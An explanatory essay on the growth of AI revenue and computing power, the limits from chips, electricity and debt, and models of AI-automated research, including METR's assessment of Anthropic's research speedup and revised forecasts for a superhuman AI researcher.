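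The change looks worse than it was when set against the $70 billion figure that news outlets reported in September. Sources later told Axios that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October).

If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes on $80, the developer can record either $100 or $80 in sales. Either rule gives nearly the same growth rate if it is used throughout and the partners' share of sales and the size of their cut stay constant. Switching rules partway creates a jump. A switch that raises the total from $50 billion to $70 billion looks like half a doubling, even though customers have paid no more. Because Anthropic and OpenAI use different rules, their totals are not directly comparable, and a combined figure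 may add two different kinds of revenue.

### Productivity

Revenue shows how much customers pay for AI but not how much more they produce with it, and people are poor judges of that themselves. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are now long out of date.

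METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with newer models. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This shows that a better model can speed up a person's work, at least when success is easy to measure, but the experiment covered only one task and didn't compare work with and without AI.

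National statistics show much less. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centers has raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI and from shareholders' wealth, so they would appear even if nobody used the new data centers productively. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

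AI sales can grow very fast without visibly affecting national productivity, because they are still small compared with the economy. The $100 billion a year that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic in July equals about a third of 1% of US GDP, and many of their customers are in other countries. Even if customers gained twice what they paid, the effect would be hard to distinguish from normal changes in national productivity. Five more doublings would bring sales to roughly a tenth of today's US GDP, and gains on that scale would be easy to detect.

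## What could stop computing power from growing at this rate?

A company can get more computing power when chipmakers produce more chips or when it takes a larger share of them. Its share cannot exceed 100%, but production can keep growing as long as people find the money, factories and electricity for it.

### Taking a larger share

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's AI computing power roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works out where that leads. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world total, and they keep quadrupling while the total keeps tripling. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, so after t years it is

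share = 20% × (4/3)^t.

That would give them 41% of the world total after two and a half years, about 84% after five, and all of it after 5.6. From then on, they could grow no faster than the world total.

Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' real share was 15 to 20% at the end of 2025, but warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data. With xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half. If those five had 40% and grew at the same pace, their share would reach 100% in just over three years. Many of the world's other AI chips are already used to select the posts and advertisements that people see on social media, a profitable business that the laboratories would have to outbid.

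A single training run has more room to grow. In 2025 a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. A run that used all of that capacity would be 40 times as large without any new chips, but a company with 15% of it could make its run only six times as large, and only by suspending its experiments and its service to customers.

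### Longer runs and more reinforcement learning

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer, which has a limit of its own. If a company wants to release a model on a certain date, starting earlier gives it more training time but commits it to older chips and methods. Suppose better chips and methods together make each month of training g times as productive every year. A run of L years then achieves an amount proportional to L / g^L, which is largest when

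L = 1 / ln g.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and chips' performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If runs kept getting longer at the same rate, they would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve by a factor of 10 each year, as Epoch AI has more recently suggested they might, the best length would be only 4.6 months.

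This source of growth may already have ended, since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

Compute for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total training compute only while its share of the total is rising. Suppose, for illustration, that its share starts at 5% and triples every year while the total grows fivefold. Compute for reinforcement learning would then grow 15-fold a year, but it would take up all training compute in less than three years. Developers may reach that limit quickly because reinforcement learning scales much worse than text-prediction training, a finding by the philosopher Toby Ord that is summarized in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Each further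 improvement therefore takes a larger increase in compute.

### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the industry's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry buys chips. For computing power to grow 4 times a year while performance per dollar improves 1.49 times, spending has to grow 4/1.49, or about 2.7, times a year. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027, Epoch AI's rough figure for AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers).

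| Year | Spending needed | Computing power bought that year (2027 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 1 |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 4 |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | 16 |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | 64 |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and about 3% of US GDP. The 2029 figure is therefore 6 or 7% of today's world output, and the 2030 figure is more than half of today's US GDP.

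Actual spending is growing more slowly than that, though still very fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. At the current rate of improvement, that 60% increase in spending would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power. Buying four times as much would cost almost $2.6 trillion.

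Whether companies should spend so much depends on what AI turns out to be worth. *AI in 2030* mentions a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, so the best level of investment quickly reaches 10% or more of world GDP. But the cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on this construction. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI concludes that they could keep up fourfold growth only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

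### Chips, packaging and memory

Growth could also slow if manufacturers can't make enough chips, however much buyers spend. An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic very quickly. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough to work together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic and does most of this packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

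Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025 but only about 12% of the most advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They could take little more of the packaging and memory, so output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity. They could still increase their share of the logic about eightfold by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers.

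The component that most limits AI chip production has changed over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded and memory became scarcer. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Logic is now in short supply too, and SemiAnalysis argues in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the big cloud companies would spend even more if the factories could supply them. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that TSMC was still short of both packaging and its most advanced logic.

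TSMC's packaging capacity shows how fast a supplier can expand. It rose from about 14,500 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports market rumors of at least 200,000. If TSMC reaches 200,000 at the end of 2027, capacity will have grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2025. Pilz and colleagues measured a 1.6-fold yearly improvement per chip. Together, these rates would let computing power grow about 2.7-fold a year, provided that newer chips take up no more of a wafer. This is close to the world's recent growth rate but well short of fourfold.

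Shortages also raise prices. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and TSMC is considering a 20% increase in its packaging prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. If higher prices cancelled out all the improvement in chips, spending would have to quadruple each year for computing power to do the same, rising from $1 trillion to $16 trillion in two years.

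### Electricity and construction

The largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, according to *AI in 2030*. That is about 12 times what San Diego draws on average, and only the largest power plants generate that much. The world as a whole has enough electricity. Epoch AI expects AI to use about 1.2% of it in 2030, or 2.4% if AI's consumption doubles every year.

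The difficulty is delivering so much power to one site on time. A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power at the site, from gas or from solar panels with batteries. It can also divide a training run among several data centers, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. These options make power a weaker limit than one would expect from the 10 gigawatts alone, though nobody has yet shown that they work at that scale.

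Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

| What has to happen | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
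| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The wait grows by about a year each time the investment grows tenfold. Because the returns are uncertain, investors prefer to see what one step earns before paying for the next, so a longer wait delays their next investment. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, then worth over $15 billion, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if its value kept multiplying by 2.2 each year, but that lengthening waits would delay this until about 2035.

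Investors have not been that patient so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Builders can also move much faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. There are some signs of delay. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but the cut was only about 3% of its plan.

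### Training data

Developers could run out of training text before they run out of chips. *AI in 2030* puts the amount of public text written by people at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ fragments, while training datasets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate a dataset grows tenfold in 2.3 years, so the text would last only 2.3 years longer under the highest estimate than under the lowest. Epoch AI thinks developers could use it all before 2030, and possibly before 2027.

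Images, audio and video might expand the stock of data tenfold or more, but it isn't clear how much models would learn from them. Models can also write their own training material. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion fragments of text a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used human-written problems totaling an estimated few tens of millions of fragments, and generated trillions of fragments of text from them.

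A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop training compute from growing. But AI-generated training data works best where software can check the answers, so the shortage may push even more training toward mathematics and programming.

### The cost of long tasks

Companies have to earn back what they spend on computing power, and that would be harder if AI cost more than people on the longest tasks. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a 2025 METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work. It divides the amount a model needs to spend on each task to reach a given time horizon by that horizon.

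At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending.

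The evidence is weaker than these figures make it look. Ord notes that the chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from an older, more expensive model. Dividing the spending limit by a model's 50% horizon can also overstate the hourly cost, because the horizon depends partly on successes with much longer tasks, and the limit has to be high enough for those too. If reaching a two-hour horizon takes some successes on eight-hour tasks, dividing by two hours instead of eight overstates the cost fourfold.

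High costs also don't last. If prices keep falling as fast as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured, work that costs $350 an hour would cost $35 to $70 a year later. The first model to manage a long task may be too expensive to use, but a cheaper one would arrive in closer to a year than a decade. For now, customers want more AI output than the industry can supply, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand seems to be growing much faster than capacity.

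### Borrowed money

Companies used to pay for most of this construction out of their profits, but they are borrowing more and more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

A year later the bank expected the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It estimated their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The off-balance-sheet commitments are often leases and guarantees that support a separate company set up to own a data center. That company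 does the borrowing, so the debt doesn't appear in the cloud company's accounts, but the cloud company may still have to pay if the project fails.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a supplier funds its own customer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though nobody outside the deal has bought anything. This makes sales a less reliable sign of real demand, though the deal may still be a good investment. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

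Investors could end the growth much more abruptly than a shortage of chips or electricity could, because they can change their minds in a week. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. The bank found little spillover to other markets. It warned that these commitments could come under strain if people expected less revenue from AI. It also thinks so much borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make further construction more expensive.

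None of this shows that a crash is coming. A central bank's job is to look for what could go wrong, and borrowing would also be growing if AI were about to earn the money back.

### Can the growth last until 2030?

In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecast that training compute would probably keep growing 4 to 5 times a year until 2030, reaching about 1,000 times its 2025 level. It saw no single convincing reason for the growth to stop sooner if investment kept rising. By May 2026, it argued that growth in computing power at the leading developers could not last without an economic transformation. The two conclusions are compatible because the 2025 forecast is about single training runs. These used a small share of the world's computing power, so they could keep growing by taking a larger share even if the total grew more slowly.

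How much larger the share must be depends on how fast the world's AI computing power grows. *AI in 2030* assumed 2.3 times a year, which is 64-fold in five years. For a training run to grow 1,000-fold in that time without getting longer, its share of the total would have to rise about 16-fold, from 2.5% to 39%. One company seems unlikely to control that much. If the total instead triples every year, as it did in 2025, it grows 243-fold and the run needs only about 10%, which a company the size of OpenAI could plausibly control.

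So the forecast for 2030 depends on the world total continuing to roughly triple each year. Chips improve 1.49 times a year, so spending would have to double each year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2027 and $16 trillion in 2030. TrendForce forecasts only $1.5 trillion for 2027. Training compute can probably keep up its pace for another year or two, while developers can still expand their shares of the world total, but growth of 4 to 5 times a year all the way to 2030 looks unlikely unless AI begins to pay for itself on a far larger scale. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), advised by nominees from over 30 countries, find it plausible that AI progress slows or levels off by 2030, continues at its current pace or accelerates dramatically.

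### Slower growth is not a standstill

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled from 1 to 3, so companies added 2 in the past year. Suppose also that from now on they spend the same amount every year, chips keep improving by a factor of 1.49 each year, and nobody retires the old ones.

| Years after spending stops growing | Added that year | Total stock | Growth over the year |
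|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 times |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 4.4 | 10.4 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 6.6 | 17.0 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 9.9 | 26.9 | 1.6 times |

The stock of computing power doubles in the first year and is nine times as large after four years. If it had kept tripling, it would be 81 times as large. Growth eventually settles at 1.49 times a year, the rate at which the chips improve. Computing power would shrink only if companies cut spending so far that they no longer replaced worn-out chips.

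Growth of 1.49 times a year is still exponential, but it means doubling about every 21 months, whereas training compute has doubled every five or six. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will start growing three to four times more slowly at some point between 2027 and 2029. An increase like the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

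## How would progress change if computing power grew more slowly, or if AI did the research?

Computing power at the leading developers will probably grow more slowly within a few years, because they can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips. How much this would slow AI progress depends on where better training methods come from. If researchers find them mainly by running experiments on large numbers of chips, methods would also improve more slowly. If researchers' work matters more, AI that can do research might maintain the pace or even increase it.

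The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research produces ideas covers both cases:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the methods. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and E is the input to research, such as experiments. The exponent λ is how much extra input helps. With λ = 1, twice the input gives twice the progress, and with a lower λ, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing. The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

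growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

With β = 1 and a constant input, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. Researchers use up the easy improvements first. One example is removing duplicated text from training data, which improves models but works only once (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so

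growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Exponential progress in methods therefore requires exponentially growing research input.

### If computing power is the limit

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the only input that matters is the computing power researchers use for experiments. They also assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then

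growth rate of the horizon = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

If a developer always divides its computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, g. Replacing the growth rate of A with (λ/β) × g gives

growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that γ is constant. If so, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power doubled every year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate would halve, and horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. In OpenAI's data, horizons and computing power grew at almost the same rate. If OpenAI's computing power grew only as fast as chips' performance per dollar, which grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the model implies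 that horizons would double about every 21 months.

A constant γ also implies that, for models trained with the same methods, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the biggest one. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

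Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families. It also tests only the link between training compute and horizons. It can't test the more debatable assumption, that fewer experiments would slow progress in methods proportionally, because it compares models that share the same methods.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing. Under these projections, computing power grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

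The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that standard later, so more of the remaining growth happens at the slow rate. Suppose a slowdown triples the horizon's doubling time. A milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began would take three years, a delay of two years, and one that was three years away would take nine, a delay of six.

### Does the faster doubling undermine the forecast?

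The forecast assumes that horizons double every seven months as long as computing power keeps growing at its past rate. METR's latest estimate is that they double every 3.6 months. The model would have predicted this if computing power had sped up as much, but OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, or doubled every six months. Horizons have therefore grown faster relative to computing power than the model predicts.

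Reinforcement learning may have changed how much a given increase in compute improves the horizon. In that case, γ is now higher, and halving the growth of computing power would still halve the growth of horizons, but from a faster starting rate. Or an input that the model leaves out, such as research done by AI, may have started to grow quickly. Slower growth in computing power would then matter less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated. We can't tell from the horizon data alone which explanation is right.

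Either way, the faster doubling makes 2033 look too late. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which is 2.7 doublings from the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks around September 2027. If each doubling took twice as long, they would reach them in mid-2028, when OpenAI's projected slowdown would barely have begun. These dates are rough, because the 27 hours apply only to tasks with checkable answers. But a slowdown after 2028 would mostly delay milestones for tasks much longer than a month.

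### When AI supplies the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and that experiments need no extra computing power. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the input E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

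| λ − β | Months for each of the first four doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Faster than exponential |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Slower than exponential |

As with hyperbolic growth, the formula in the first row breaks down at a finite date, because all the doublings together take no more than 41 months. AI also improves itself in the last row, but there the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers. Self-improvement therefore leads to runaway growth only if λ is greater than β. Researchers call that outcome a software intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips.

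Researchers disagree about how far AI labor can replace experiments. Someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a formula that gives both inputs similar weight:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With ten times as much labor and no extra computing power, progress is 3.5 times as fast. The feedback loop is also weaker, since only labor grows with A. Growth accelerates only if β is less than 0.55.

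In this formula, more labor always helps. But if labor can't replace experiments as easily as the formula assumes, there is a limit to how much it can speed up research, just as there is a limit to how much AI can speed up a worker when it can do only part of the job. A team that spends half its time waiting for experiments can at most double its speed, however fast its researchers work. Faster researchers might raise this limit somewhat by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency showed up only at large scale, so small experiments would not have revealed them.

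The historical record is too imprecise to settle the question. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter estimates of past software progress nearly tenfold. It also suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of that progress.

Better models also bring in revenue, which developers can spend on more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The total appears to be growing faster than exponentially largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

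### More AI researchers, or better ones?

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, where no number of first-year computer science students would match one of the field's leading inventors. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks.

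Greater efficiency in AI can't make up for a narrow range of research tasks it can do, or the reverse. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. Using Tadepalli's estimate of how much the tasks depend on one another, even unlimited AI labor would make research only about six times as productive, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

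Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement. The efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The capability return measures the same thing for the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. With fixed numbers of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
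|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how the lengths of research tasks are distributed. The efficiency estimate comes from earlier studies of algorithmic progress, whose results differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli ran many simulations with values drawn at random to reflect the uncertainty, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. An intelligence explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

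Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training can't slow them down. Adding that limit would make an explosion less likely, so the 49% is not a forecast. In the model, the outcome depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. That result is more useful than the 49% because time horizons, the measure people watch most closely, track capability instead.

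### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this feedback has begun comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave METR free use of its models.

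METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. The public evidence it relies on is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its most powerful line of models, could explain the results from public models alone, with no lasting change in speed. The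 unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted key measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so the reasoning behind the 80% isn't public. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers", and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

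METR also disclosed pressures on its own judgment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could also lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

People were still running the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The assessment measures people working with AI, so it can't show whether progress would keep accelerating without people.

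The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic has set a threshold near this level. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company has to declare "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in an unpublished version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

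### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

To double overall progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Suppose growing training compute and improving methods each contribute half the progress. If compute keeps contributing the same amount, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

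Labor is also only one input to better methods. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labor. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates that the required increase is four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the required increase may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

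Such reports are weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed its questions. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

Counting code can overstate how much AI raises productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In a July note, METR (2026) says that AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also speed people up most on minor programs that they would never have written before. After allowing for this second effect, METR estimated that Anthropic's researchers were about 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive.

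Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even a fourfold speedup, if that means AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. All these estimates are well below tenfold. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly between the summer and October, or another input helped.

### The case that more experiments did much of the work

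METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the most detailed reply to METR, identifies this as the other input. It argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to provide more, because each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable when AI produces more ideas and writes the code to test them.

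Suppose AI multiplies research labor by K and the company multiplies computing power for experiments by K as well. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K,

with labor responsible for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and gives 36% to the additional experiments.

The same calculation helps with the puzzle about researchers' speed. For methods to improve three times as fast, labor has to increase 7.4-fold if computing power for experiments stays the same, but only threefold if computing power triples too. Threefold is not far above METR's summer estimate.

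But Tadepalli's split assumes that a company can expand its experiments without paying ever more for each extra chip. If Anthropic had to take chips from training or from paying customers, it would have expanded its experiments less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Calling the extra experiments a separate cause is also debatable if Anthropic paid for them only because AI had made its researchers faster.

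The distinction is essential, though, for predicting the effect of a slowdown in computing power. The acceleration could continue with the same number of chips if AI labor alone caused it, but if much of it came from running more experiments, it would weaken once Anthropic could no longer increase their number. Data on how Anthropic divides its computing power would help settle this. The company has begun publishing some, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but during METR's visit it dropped a planned check of the split between safety and capabilities research.

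### The revised forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A 1.7-fold speedup is about 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9.

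They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI that a company would rather use alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
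|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

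These methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. They rely heavily on METR's assessment and on what Anthropic and its employees report about themselves. The first and third also leave out any further speedup from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress if that speedup is large.

The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure makes the model fit, but it doesn't explain the failure. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about what went wrong, and that they published quickly and may have made errors. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the speedup in the remaining runs grew more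 slowly than in most of the runs they had kept before.

Greenblatt was surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the size of the surprise depends on METR's 80% figure. With Tadepalli's 44% instead, AI itself would speed up progress by about 1.4 times, not far above Greenblatt's range, and the runs behind the February date would no longer match.

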